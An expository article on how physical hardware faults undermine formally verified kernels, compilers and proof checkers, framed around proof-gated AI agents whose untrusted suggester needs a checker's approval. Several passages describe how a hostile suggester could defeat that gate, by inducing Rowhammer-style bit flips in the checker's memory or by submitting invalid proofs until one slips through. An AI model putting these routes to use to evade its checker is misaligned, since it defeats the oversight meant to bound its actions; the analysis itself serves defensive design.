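# Physical hardware assumptions beneath formally verified reasoning

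## Proof-gated agents and the ways computers fail

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a precise specification. Researchers have proved such theorems about operating-system kernels, compilers and even proof checkers. These theorems are about a machine model, a formal description of how each instruction changes a computer's registers and memory. But the program runs on a physical chip, and chips sometimes do things the model rules out. For example, a stray particle can flip a stored bit, or a defect that factory tests missed can make a multiplication come out wrong.

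Most software has so many bugs of its own that its users can ignore such events. They matter more where a proof is the only barrier between an untrusted program and the outside world, as in a proof-gated agent. The agent takes a proposed action only if its checker, a small trusted program that decides whether proofs are valid, accepts a proof about that action. Otherwise it takes a default action.

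### The suggester, the checker and the fallback

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares formalized the design as the "suggester-verifier architecture". It is closely related to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would be an improvement.

Their agent makes a single observation $o$ and picks a single action $a$, each from a finite set. It has a fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$, a rule that assigns a default action $\pi_{fb}(o)$ to every possible observation. A suggester, which may be very clever and which nobody has to trust, takes in $o$ and returns either an error or an action $a$ together with a formal proof of

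$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)).$$

$EU(o,a)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$ after observation $o$, a number between 0 and 1. Its definition includes nearly everything the agent's designers believe about the environment. The right-hand side is the same quantity for the fallback action, so the inequality means that $a$ is at least as good as the fallback in expectation. The proof must use the axioms of a fixed theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes action $a$. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action, $\pi_{fb}(o)$.

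The agent either follows the fallback policy or takes an action that $T$ proves is at least as good. Anyone who believes the theorems of $T$ should therefore believe that the agent does no worse than its fallback, however bad the suggester is. Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as a starting fallback because it is "at least unlikely to destroy the world".

Besides belief in $T$, the argument requires hardware that checks the proof correctly and then carries out the action it checked. If the checker wrongly accepts an absurd proposal, the agent has no estimate that could expose the error, because it holds only a definition of $EU(o,a)$ and never calculates its value. The designers knew that hardware fails. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) lists cosmic rays and unexpected failures among the things that can stop an agent from installing the successor it intended, and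 both papers include a term for such breakdowns in the expected-utility equation.

### One decision inside a physical machine

Suppose the agent controls a valve in a chemical plant. The fallback is to keep the valve shut, and the suggester proposes opening it by 20 per cent.

A sensor reading is stored in memory as $o$ before any proof exists. If a bit of $o$ flips, the suggester and the checker both use the wrong value, and the checker may correctly accept a proof about a state the plant is not in.

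The machine then writes the proof into memory and the checker reads it back, a step where little can go wrong. *Validating the Safety Proofs* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety and the recipient independently works out what the proof must show. If someone tampers with the proof, it usually becomes invalid or proves something else, and the checker rejects it. If the altered proof still proves the right statement, the guarantee holds. The same reasoning applies to an accidental bit flip. Damage to the proof alone can block a good action, but it cannot make a working checker accept a bad one. The axioms, the stored target inequality and the checker's own code lack this protection because the checker does not verify them.

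A proof checker makes a long series of small comparisons in the processor. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C code and validated one example proof in 1.4 milliseconds. A small, fast checker exposes few instructions to random faults, and only briefly. A fault can still make two different formulas compare as equal, which lets an invalid step pass.

The result of checking a proof is a yes or a no, however long the proof, and the processor typically acts on it with a conditional branch to one address for accepting or another for rejecting. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, a study of defective servers at Google, observe that a jump to a rogue address will probably crash the program, whereas a wrong jump between two valid addresses is more likely to go unnoticed. An error that swaps accept and reject is of the second kind, because both addresses are valid.

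After the checker accepts a proof, the machine copies the approved action into a command and sends it to the valve. If the command's value is 20, or 00010100 in binary, flipping the bit worth 64 changes it to 84, and the checker won't catch the error because it has already finished. The valve's motor can also jam. In both cases, the valve ends up in the wrong position even though the checker's verdict was correct. These failures differ from false acceptances, in which the checker reports an invalid proof as valid, and a bound on the agent's risk must include both kinds.

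An action in the model also includes the agent's next internal state. A single false acceptance can therefore replace the checker with a worse one, and the harm from a fault that lasted a nanosecond can then continue indefinitely.

### Five kinds of hardware fault

Soft errors are the errors people usually mean when they talk about cosmic rays. A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower, or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, leaves electric charge in the silicon, and enough charge in the wrong place flips a bit. The chip isn't damaged, and rerunning the computation will almost certainly give the right result. However, one particle can flip several cells, and *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) warns that these multiple flips may defeat error-correcting codes.

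Manufacturing defects are lasting flaws that differ from chip to chip. A defective chip that passes the factory's tests is called a test escape. Factories have little time to find these defects. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, a 2025 paper from Google by Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, reports that the industry often regards more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical. Some chips pass because the flaw starts as a weak spot, and they begin to fail weeks or months into service, which engineers call early-life failure.

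A permanent defect may give different wrong answers on different runs, or no wrong answer at all. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a processor and forced one control signal, which indicates that the first operand is ready, to stay on permanently. They then ran the same multiplication twice in a row. The first run used a zero because the real operand had not yet arrived, and the second used the correct value. Repeating a computation on a defective chip can therefore expose the defect, but passing a test once is weak evidence that a chip is sound.

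Ageing is wear in a chip that initially had no flaw. Transistors slowly change their behaviour with use, and designers leave voltage and speed margins so that the change causes no errors within the chip's expected lifetime. Mitra and colleagues usually see early-life failures long before the end of that lifetime, so they do not attribute them to ageing.

A design bug is a mistake in the plan of the chip, so most or all chips of that model share it. A second processor of the same model therefore gives no protection against it. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD disclosed a design bug in its Zen 5 processors. RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers, could return zero far too often while setting the flag that means "success". The bug affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form.

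The remaining kind comes from the memory's own traffic. *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works in DRAM, the main memory of most computers. A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor, and a wire called the wordline opens a whole row of cells at once. While a wordline is on, tiny imperfections near it trap electrons. When the wordline switches off, the imperfections release the electrons, and some drift into a cell in a neighbouring row. One opening has almost no effect, but enough openings before the memory refreshes that cell's charge will flip its bit, an effect called Rowhammer. A related effect, RowPress, needs far fewer openings because the row stays open for a long time.

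Both effects reach only the immediately adjacent rows. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a third effect, which travels along the columns of the memory array and flipped bits in as many as 3,072 rows, so protecting the adjacent rows is no longer enough.

Unlike the other kinds, disturbance is a fault that software can cause on purpose, by choosing which addresses to read. This is a concern for proof-gated agents because the suggester is untrusted software. If it shares memory chips with the checker, it may be able to flip the checker's bits without writing to them. Fault rates measured under ordinary workloads would be a poor guide to this risk.

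### Crashes and silent corruption

Many faults have no effect because the program either never uses the wrong bit or multiplies it by zero. Others make the program crash or hang. In the worst case, called silent data corruption, the program finishes normally but delivers a wrong result with no sign of an error. Mitra and colleagues report that large distributed systems often rely on a "fail stop" assumption, that any hardware error will promptly halt the software, and that this assumption no longer holds.

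The difference between a crash and a silent error is large for a proof-gated agent. A checker that crashes accepts nothing, so a crash has about the same effect as a rejected proof, provided that engineers have built the actuator to carry out the fallback when no command arrives. A false acceptance can only come from a silent error.

### Unequal costs

False rejection is the opposite mistake, in which the checker reports a valid proof as invalid. The agent then takes the fallback action and loses the difference $EU(o,a) - EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$. If opening the valve has an expected utility of 0.92 and keeping it shut has 0.90, a false rejection loses 0.02. Only a valid proof ensures that the untrusted suggester's action has a higher expected utility than the fallback, so after a false acceptance the action's expected utility could be 0. The agent would then lose 0.90, which is 45 times as much.

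The rate of false acceptances also depends on the suggester, since a checker can accept an invalid proof only if it receives one. Suppose hardware faults make the checker accept one invalid proof in a billion. With an honest suggester that gets one proof in a thousand wrong, the checker accepts an invalid proof once in $10^{12}$ decisions. A hostile suggester that submits a million invalid proofs a day gets one accepted about every 1,000 days. An agent with a hostile suggester therefore needs a limit on attempts as well as a good checker.

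The asymmetry also depends on the default being tolerable. The target inequality compares an action with the default but does not guarantee that the default itself is acceptable. Shutting a valve is safe in some plants but cuts off the coolant in others. Where doing nothing is dangerous, a false rejection can be as harmful as a false acceptance.

### Rates per hour and shares of chips

Engineers state the rate of random faults in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A processor with a silent-error rate of 100 FIT makes one such error every ten million hours on average, or roughly 1,140 years. The chance that an error falls inside one particular 1.4-millisecond check is about 4 in $10^{14}$. Ten thousand of these processors together produce an error every 1,000 hours on average, or about six weeks.

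Defects need a different unit, defective parts per million (DPM), because the first concern is whether the agent's chip is defective at all. Mitra and colleagues report that the industry expects 100 to 500 DPM or less among commodity processors, but their own counts at Google are about ten times higher. At 500 DPM, a single chip has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being defective, and a buyer of 10,000 chips should expect five defective ones.

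Multiplying DPM by FIT gives an average that hides how unevenly the risk is spread. Suppose that a defective chip makes a silent error every 1,000 hours, a rate of one million FIT. At 500 DPM, defects then add an average of 500 FIT per chip, five times the 100 FIT of the example above. But all of this extra risk falls on one owner in 2,000. If an agent quotes the average for its own hardware, the figure reflects its uncertainty about whether its chip is defective.

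### How error-correcting codes work

An error-correcting code, or ECC, stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory system can find and repair a limited number of flips. A Hamming code small enough to follow by hand puts four data bits and three check bits in seven positions. The check bits sit at positions 1, 2 and 4, and the encoder sets each of them so that one group of positions holds an even number of ones:

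| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The data 1011 become 0110011. If position 5 flips, the groups of check bits 1 and 4 have odd parity, while the group of check bit 2 stays even. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the decoder flips position 5 back. The pattern of failed checks, called the syndrome, depends only on which bits flipped.

If positions 5 and 6 flip together, the groups of check bits 1 and 2 turn odd, and the decoder wrongly flips position 3, which was correct. It then outputs 0101 instead of 1011 and reports success. Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even prevents this error. A single flip makes the total odd, whereas a double flip leaves it even while other checks fail, so the decoder can report an error it cannot correct. The extended code corrects any single flip and detects any double flip. Standard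 DDR4 server modules carry eight extra bits for every 64 bits of data, and most processors use them for a code of this type (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Cerberus*).

Three or more flipped bits can still produce the same syndrome as a single flip. *RangeGuard* (2026) estimates how often this happens in graphics processors, which store 16 check bits per 256 bits of data. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 syndromes, and 272 of them stand for a single flip in one of the 272 stored bits. A badly corrupted word produces one of those 272 about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the code catches about 99.6 per cent of errors beyond two bits. If the designers use the same 16 bits to repair any damaged group of eight bits, many more syndromes trigger a repair, and the code catches only about 86.8 per cent of the errors it cannot correct. A proof-gated agent should probably prefer detection to repair, since it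 can treat every detected error as a rejection.

One layer of ECC can make another less effective. DDR5 memory chips correct single flips internally, with eight check bits per 128 bits of data, before the processor applies its own error-correcting code. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a simple two-layer scheme like this, the inner code turns about 45 per cent of double flips into triple flips, and the outer code then miscorrects about 55 per cent of those as single flips. Roughly a quarter of double flips would therefore corrupt data silently. To guard against this, DDR5 has a rule that confines any mistaken repair to a small region of bits.

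All these codes protect data in storage and, in some designs, on the way to and from the memory chips. They cannot detect a wrong verdict computed by the processor, because the encoder generates valid check bits for whatever data it receives.

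## What verified kernels, compilers and proof checkers assume about the machine

A proof-gated agent needs something to stop the suggester from writing to the checker's memory. On most computers, the operating-system kernel does this. It has full access to the hardware and decides which parts of memory every other program may use. The agent also needs a compiler to turn the checker's source code into machine instructions, and the checker has to implement its logic correctly. Researchers have proved strong theorems about kernels, compilers and proof checkers, and every one of these theorems depends on assumptions about the hardware.

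### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code does what a formal specification requires. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved everything else. The compiler has since left the list on some processor architectures, because an automatic tool now proves that the compiled binary matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions that remain.

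Some of these assumptions concern code that the proof leaves out. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. If the entry code saved a register in the wrong place, the C code would still run as proved, but on a wrong record of the calling program's request. About 1,200 more lines of boot code bring the kernel into its initial state. Klein and colleagues report that around 80 per cent of the properties they proved relate to preserving invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation must keep true. If the boot code left an invariant false at the start, the proof would give no reason to expect the kernel to behave correctly afterwards.

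Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, and recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The proof does not model either and assumes that the assembly code manages them correctly. Suppose the kernel takes a page of memory from the suggester and gives it to the checker, but the old translation stays in the TLB. The suggester can then still write to that page, even though it no longer has access in the model.

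Virtual memory, which gives each program its own map of addresses, has a weaker guarantee than the rest. The proof fully covers how the kernel uses it to keep programs apart. But the kernel's own reads and writes also go through virtual memory, and for these the developers assumed that memory behaves in a standard way. They proved the conditions on the kernel that they thought were needed to justify this assumption, but no machine check shows that they thought of every condition. If they missed one, the kernel could write to a different physical address from the one in the proof.

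Network cards, disks and graphics cards often use direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing memory without going through the processor. seL4's developers assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave. A misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel or the checker even if no program executed a forbidden instruction. For the proof to hold on a machine with these devices, someone must formally verify their drivers too. This matters if the suggester runs on a graphics card, because an untrusted program may then control a device that can reach the checker's memory.

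The assumption about side channels applies only to seL4's proof that secrets do not leak. It requires the model to include every route by which one program could learn about another. The developers know that the model omits some routes, such as timing. A violation exposes information but leaves the kernel's actions correct. This matters little for a proof-gated agent unless the checker holds a secret, such as a key that authenticates its commands to the valve.

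The developers cover all physical faults with one assumption, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with and runs within its operating conditions. If the hardware is faulty, or if "a cosmic ray randomly changes memory", they write, "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply". They also assume that higher-order logic, which the proof uses, is consistent, and that their theorem prover checked this particular proof correctly. They consider the assumptions about the machine and the unproved code much more likely to cause trouble than those about the logic and the prover.

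### CakeML's compiler theorem

CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, with a compiler that its developers proved correct in the HOL4 theorem prover. The proof goes down to the actual bytes of machine code. Suppose that the compiler succeeds on a source program. Leaving out the bookkeeping for input and output, the theorem that Fox, Myreen and colleagues (2017), in *Verified Compilation of CakeML to Multiple Machine-Code Targets*, proved about the resulting $bytes$ is

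$$\text{config\_ok}(cc,mc)\wedge\text{code\_installed}(bytes,cc,mc,ms)\Rightarrow\text{machine\_sem}(mc,ms)\subseteq\text{extend}(B).$$

Here $cc$ is the compiler's configuration, $mc$ describes the target machine and its surroundings, and $ms$ is the machine's state when the program starts. $B$ is the set of behaviours that the language definition allows for the source program. A behaviour records the program's input and output and whether it stops. The premises require that the configuration fits the machine, that the bytes are in memory and ready to run, and that calls to outside code, for example to write to a file, exchange data in the agreed way. If they hold, the machine can do only what the source program could have done.

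The word "extend" covers one exception, in which the program runs out of memory and stops early. For a proof-gated agent, this is no worse than a crash. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls the exception an "irritating get-out clause" and describes a later method for proving memory bounds that rule it out for particular programs.

Most of the assumptions about hardware are inside machine_sem, the set of behaviours that the machine can have. Its definition runs the machine one instruction at a time. A function called next takes the current state to the state after one instruction. Then a second function, $env$, changes the state again, to represent whatever the surrounding system does between two instructions, such as handling an interrupt. The definition also checks that the state is valid before the instruction, after it and after the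 interference. The proof works for every $env$ that satisfies

$$\text{proj}(env(s))=\text{proj}(s),$$

where proj picks out the parts of a state $s$ on which CakeML depends. An interrupt handler may use any register it likes, provided that it restores the contents before it hands back control.

A soft error in a register is also a change between two instructions, and if CakeML depends on that register, the change breaks this equation. A defective multiplier causes a different failure, in which the processor executes an instruction and reaches a state other than the one `next` gives. No premise of the theorem covers this possibility. The theorem is about the states of a mathematical machine, and it is a separate assumption that a real chip moves through the same states.

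### The x86 and ARM targets

CakeML now compiles for six processor architectures. The configurations that Fox and colleagues give for three of them differ in ways that affect what a flipped bit can do:

| | x86-64 | ARMv6 | ARMv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word size | 64 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
| Order of bytes in memory | least significant first | least significant first | least significant first |
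| Instruction alignment | 1 byte | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Number of registers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Registers the compiler avoids | 4, 5 | 13, 15 | 31 |

Each target also has its own definition of a valid state. On ARMv6, an older 32-bit architecture, the processor must be in one of seven legal operating modes, read data with the least significant byte first and lack ARM's security extensions. The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, must be a multiple of four. Execution in the model must not have reached an instruction whose effect ARM leaves unpredictable. The processor must not be in Thumb or Jazelle mode, which would make it decode the same bytes as a different kind of instruction. One bit of the status register selects Thumb mode, so flipping that bit alone makes the state invalid.

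On x86-64, instructions vary in length and can start at any address, so no alignment rule catches a wrong program counter. Fox and colleagues give the example of a ten-byte instruction, 48 BB F0 DE BC 9A 78 56 34 12, which loads a 64-bit constant into a register. If the instruction starts at an even address and the lowest bit of the program counter flips, the processor starts reading at BB. From there, the bytes form three legal instructions that are not in the program. The first loads a 32-bit constant, the second is a conditional jump (78 56), and the third, which runs if the jump isn't taken, changes another register (34 12).

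The theorem also depends on the accuracy of `next`. Researchers wrote the instruction models separately from CakeML and validated them against real processors, test suites or both. Validation of the ARMv8 model was still incomplete in 2017, and CakeML's publication list includes a 2022 paper on the subject by Kanabar, Fox and Myreen. seL4's verification used the same ARMv6 model as CakeML. If an agent ran a CakeML checker on seL4, a mistake in that model could therefore undermine the theorems for both systems.

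### One flipped bit

Fox and colleagues show the ARMv6 code for a tiny function that returns true if its argument equals 5,000,000 and false otherwise. The compiler represents 5,000,000 as 20,000,000, because it shifts numbers to make room for marker bits. The opening instructions put that constant in register r1, and the argument is in r0. The rest of the function is:

| Address | Machine code | Effect |
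|---|---|---|
| 1043c | e1500001 | compare r0 with r1 |
| 10440 | 1a000001 | if they are not equal, jump to 1044c |
| 10444 | e3a00018 | put 24, which stands for true, in r0 |
| 10448 | e12fff1e | return |
| 1044c | e3a00002 | put 2, which stands for false, in r0 |
| 10450 | e12fff1e | return |

The first hexadecimal digit of the jump instruction at 10440 encodes its condition. The digit 1, or 0001 in binary, means "not equal", and 0, or 0000, means "equal". If a particle flips the last of these four bits, 1a000001 becomes 0a000001, a legal instruction that jumps when the two values are equal. The function then jumps to 1044c and returns false for 5,000,000, and returns true for any other number.

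If the flip happens before the program starts, code_installed is false, because the bytes in memory are not the ones the compiler produced. If it happens during the run, it interferes with memory that CakeML depends on, and the equation for $env$ fails. No instruction in the function writes to address 10440, so a model that starts correctly can never reach this state. The theorem is still true, since an implication with a false premise holds whatever its conclusion, but nothing follows from it about this run. The flip also doesn't halt the run. The processor is in a legal mode and its program counter is a multiple of four, so the state passes even the model's validity check.

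Users would soon notice a checker whose equality test had been reversed like this, because it would reject valid proofs. A flip in the neighbouring bit is more worrying. It changes the condition to 0011, which means "lower". The function still returns true for 5,000,000 and false for every smaller natural number, but it also returns true for 5,000,001. A checker with a one-sided fault like this could go on accepting valid proofs, so an engineer could find the fault only by giving the checker proofs that it should reject.

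### HOL Light and Candle

HOL Light is a theorem prover for higher-order logic. All its theorems pass through a kernel of about 400 lines of code, which implements ten basic inference rules and the rules for adding definitions. The rest of the program can create theorems only by calling this kernel, so a bug elsewhere cannot produce a false one. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light itself to check the kernel.

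Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent logic of this strength from proving its own consistency, so Harrison proved two related results. HOL Light can prove its ordinary logic consistent if given an extra axiom that supplies a larger infinite set. Without that axiom, it can prove the consistency of a weaker logic that lacks the axiom of infinity. The weaker result is still useful because almost all the bugs found in such kernels involved the renaming of variables, and those would produce a contradiction with or without infinity. Harrison verified a close model of the code that omitted the rules for definitions. Later work by CakeML's developers added those rules. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales 2014), it also closed gaps such as a programming-language feature that let programs edit a theorem after the kernel had approved it.

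Harrison assumed that the hardware was correct, writing that for most practical purposes "computers can be considered mechanically infallible" because engineers have established techniques for controlling soft errors. Hales is more guarded and ends his account of HOL Light with the disclaimer that all physical devices are prone to failure. Harrison's assumption is reasonable for mathematics, because other people can rerun a proof on other machines for years before anything depends on it. But a proof-gated agent may check a proof once and act on the result milliseconds later. Harrison's remark also concerns soft errors and predates Google's counts of defective processors.

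Candle is a clone of HOL Light built on CakeML. Its theorem, from Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, reaches the machine code. With the details of files and command-line arguments left out, it is

$$res\in\text{machine\_sem}(ms)\wedge\text{ready}(ms)\Rightarrow res\neq\text{Fail}\wedge\forall e\in\text{events}(res).\ \text{ok}(e).$$

Here $res$ is any behaviour of the machine from the starting state $ms$, and each $e$ is an input or output event. The condition ok($e$) requires any text on the output channel reserved for Candle's kernel to be the printed form of a statement derivable by the rules of higher-order logic. The premise ready($ms$) requires, among other things, that Candle's machine code is in memory and that the program counter points to its start.

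Candle's guarantee ends at the output channel. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle runs on x86-64 Linux, and a user-editable C function delivers its text, by default to standard output. The proof covers neither Linux nor that function. If a bit flips in the text on its way to the screen, the user can read a false statement that Candle never derived, much as a valve can receive a command that the checker never approved. Abrahamsson also built a simpler program, closer to what a proof-gated agent needs, which reads a finished proof from a file and reports whether it is valid. Like Candle's, its theorem extends to the machine code and takes the machine model as given.

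Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, has worked on both verified software and reflective reasoning for AI. Myreen credits Kumar's arrival with making the verified CakeML compiler happen. In the same period, Kumar and Benja Fallenstein, one of the designers of the suggester-verifier architecture, wrote *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015). They implemented the principle "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" in HOL4, but had to assume that a very large infinite set exists, again because of Gödel's theorem. They then extended the principle to help verify systems that replace themselves with new versions while keeping a safety property. Creighton (2019) reports in an interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that Kumar's team tried to prove a theorem about several such replacements in a toy world. They built much of the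 groundwork but found the task a massive undertaking.

The reflection principle starts from the mathematical fact that a proof exists, but an agent on a physical computer has only its checker's report of one. No large-cardinal axiom helps justify inferring from that report that the proof exists.

### Fetzer, Cohn and the verifiers' reply

The objection that proofs cannot establish how physical machines behave is older than any of these theorems. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that the idea of verifying programs rests on an equivocation. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a causal system, whose behavior can be known only through experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

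Ten verification researchers replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that he had attacked a straw man, since their field did not claim absolute guarantees about execution on hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had made such claims. He also stated his thesis more narrowly, saying that verification can't guarantee how a program will perform, so nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can. The two sides barely disagree on this narrower thesis. Klein and colleagues wrote of their own kernel that "Verification can never be absolute".

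Avra Cohn made a related argument after working on the proof of the Viper microprocessor. The British Ministry of Defence had designed Viper for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, and suppliers were selling it as a verified chip. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn (1989) pointed out that a proof connects two descriptions. No proof can show that either description is accurate, because logic does not apply to the device itself or to its designers' intentions.

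The verification work turned up errors in two of Viper's formal descriptions that were not present in the chips, because the manufacturer had apparently worked from other documents. In her first description of a more detailed design, Cohn swapped the names of two signal lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty description and found the mistake only later, by chance inspection. Her completed proof covered the flow of control between steps but not the arithmetic unit. Her work on the more detailed design relied on "normality assumptions", for instance that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction.

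Cohn noted that such assumptions appear in the formal theorem as the "if" part of an implication but tend to be left out of informal summaries. This still happens in the abstract of *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025), which describes a theorem that "guarantees the soundness of the entire system down to the machine code" without mentioning the ready($ms$) premise or the physical machine.

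Verification researchers now accept most of this, but reply that a proof is valuable because it narrows doubt to its assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, quote an earlier statement that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". The seL4 proof lets an evaluator study a short list of assumptions instead of suspecting every line of the kernel's C code. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. seL4's developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's timing, and whether its interface is what they intended.

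The reply is persuasive for many of the items. A reviewer can read 340 lines of assembly, and an engineer can remove a network card or verify its driver. But people can list only the assumptions they know the model makes. Murray and van Oorschot examined a model of ARM instructions about 7,000 lines long. ARM's manual describes some results as "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from moment to moment, but the model gives them all one fixed value. One could therefore prove in the model that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false of real chips. Models of this kind also implicitly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, and Rowhammer violates that assumption.

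The assumption on seL4's list that the hardware works correctly is hard to check for another reason. It covers every transistor for as long as the machine is in service. Reading cannot settle whether it holds, and testing gives only limited help. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it, and a processor with an intermittent defect fits that description well. Estimating how likely a machine is to fail during a given check calls for counts of failures in many similar machines.

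## Proofs that cover the processor or allow for faults

Some researchers have extended their proofs down to the processor's circuit, which leaves fewer assumptions about the hardware. Others have added faults to the machine model, then either proved that a program survives them or calculated how often it could go wrong.

### The Silver processor

CakeML's theorem takes the function `next` as given, and nothing in it shows that a real processor behaves like `next`. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, removed this assumption for a processor of their own design called Silver, a simple 32-bit machine that executes one instruction at a time. They verified its circuit in the same theorem prover as the compiler, so they could join the two results into a single theorem. Their running example is a program that counts the words in its input:

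| From | To | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of word counting | CakeML source code | Proof about this program |
| CakeML source code | Silver machine code | The compiler's theorem |
| Calls for input and output | Machine code that carries them out | Proof about each call |
| Silver's instruction set | Circuit, as functions in logic | Proof for any number of instructions |
| Circuit, as functions in logic | Circuit in Verilog | Proof that the translator generates on each run |
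| Circuit in Verilog | Configuration file for a chip | A commercial tool, without proof |
| Configuration file | Working processor | Assumption |

Verilog is a standard language for describing circuits. The chip is an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture.

The theorem about the processor has the form

$$\forall k.\ \exists m.\ \text{circuit}(m)\approx\text{Next}^k(ms).$$

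$\text{Next}^k(ms)$ is the state that the instruction set prescribes after $k$ instructions from the starting state $ms$, and $\text{circuit}(m)$ is the state of the circuit after $m$ clock cycles. $\approx$ means that the two states agree on memory, registers and everything else a program can see. An instruction takes several cycles, partly because the circuit has to wait for memory. The theorem does not specify what happens during those cycles, so Lööw and colleagues needed a separate lemma that the visible state does not change in any cycle after the program has finished.

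The joined theorem assumes that the program and at most about 5 MB of input are in memory, and that the memory and other devices attached to the processor behave as modelled. Under these assumptions, the circuit eventually halts with the right word count as its output, or with only the beginning of that output if the program ran out of memory. An exit code of zero guarantees that the output is complete, so an agent should ignore a verdict unless the exit code is zero.

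The compiler and the circuit are each proved correct against the same definition of `Next`, which does not appear in the joined theorem. A mistake in that definition therefore cannot undermine the result, unlike a mistake in the ARMv6 model. Lööw and colleagues also used the board to run a sorting program, the CakeML compiler and a checker for OpenTheory proofs. Existing methods could therefore produce a proof checker with a guarantee that extends down to the Verilog.

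The work also exposed a mistake in CakeML's own theorem. One of its premises, about pointer alignment, was contradictory, so no machine could satisfy it and the theorem guaranteed nothing about any run. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it until someone tried to prove that a particular machine met the premises.

The proof still assumes that the commercial tool turns the Verilog into a correct configuration, that the formal model of Verilog matches the tool's interpretation, and that the FPGA and memory chips work. In the laboratory set-up, a Python script on a neighbouring ARM processor loaded the memory and printed the output, and some unverified Verilog connected Silver to the rest of the board. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and think that much of it could be removed with a little effort.

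Timing is another assumption, though it is not on their list. In their model of Verilog, the circuit moves from one state to the next at each tick of the clock. Real signals need time to settle. If the chip is too hot, worn or short of voltage, the clock can tick before they settle, and a register then stores a wrong value. Engineers use software to check that signals will settle in time, but the software relies on a model of the chip's delays.

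Silver's proof rules out design bugs in the processor's logic, but not soft errors, manufacturing defects, ageing or memory disturbance. Many FPGAs store their configuration in memory cells, so a particle strike can change the circuit until the configuration is reloaded.

Silver is also very slow, taking about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. At that ratio, a proof check that takes a millisecond on the Intel chip would take roughly five to seven seconds on Silver, which leaves far more time for a particle to strike.

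### A light bulb and a garage door

A proof-gated agent also needs assurance about the step from the checker's verdict to the actuator. Candle's theorem does not cover the C function that delivers its text, and on Silver's board a script on another processor handled the output. Two later projects verified devices that switch something in the physical world.

Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, built a light bulb that people can switch over a network. They modelled the application, device drivers, compiler and processor as one system in the Coq proof assistant and gave a machine-checked proof that these parts work together correctly. The processor uses RISC-V, an openly published instruction set that many commercial chips also implement. They proved that any sequence of reads and writes the processor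 can exchange with its devices, including the write that sets the bulb's output pin, is the beginning of a sequence that the specification allows. An invalid packet therefore cannot switch the bulb, as long as the hardware matches the model.

For the chemical plant's valve, such a proof would cover the code that copies the approved action into a command. Erbsen and colleagues point out that bugs often arise at such boundaries because the developers on each side make subtly different assumptions.

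The team also tested their interfaces on real equipment. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020) describes replacing the hardware and the software separately with verified versions, each of which worked with the mainstream version of the other. Running verified software on a mainstream processor is a useful test of the instruction-set model, but it covers only the cases that come up while the software runs.

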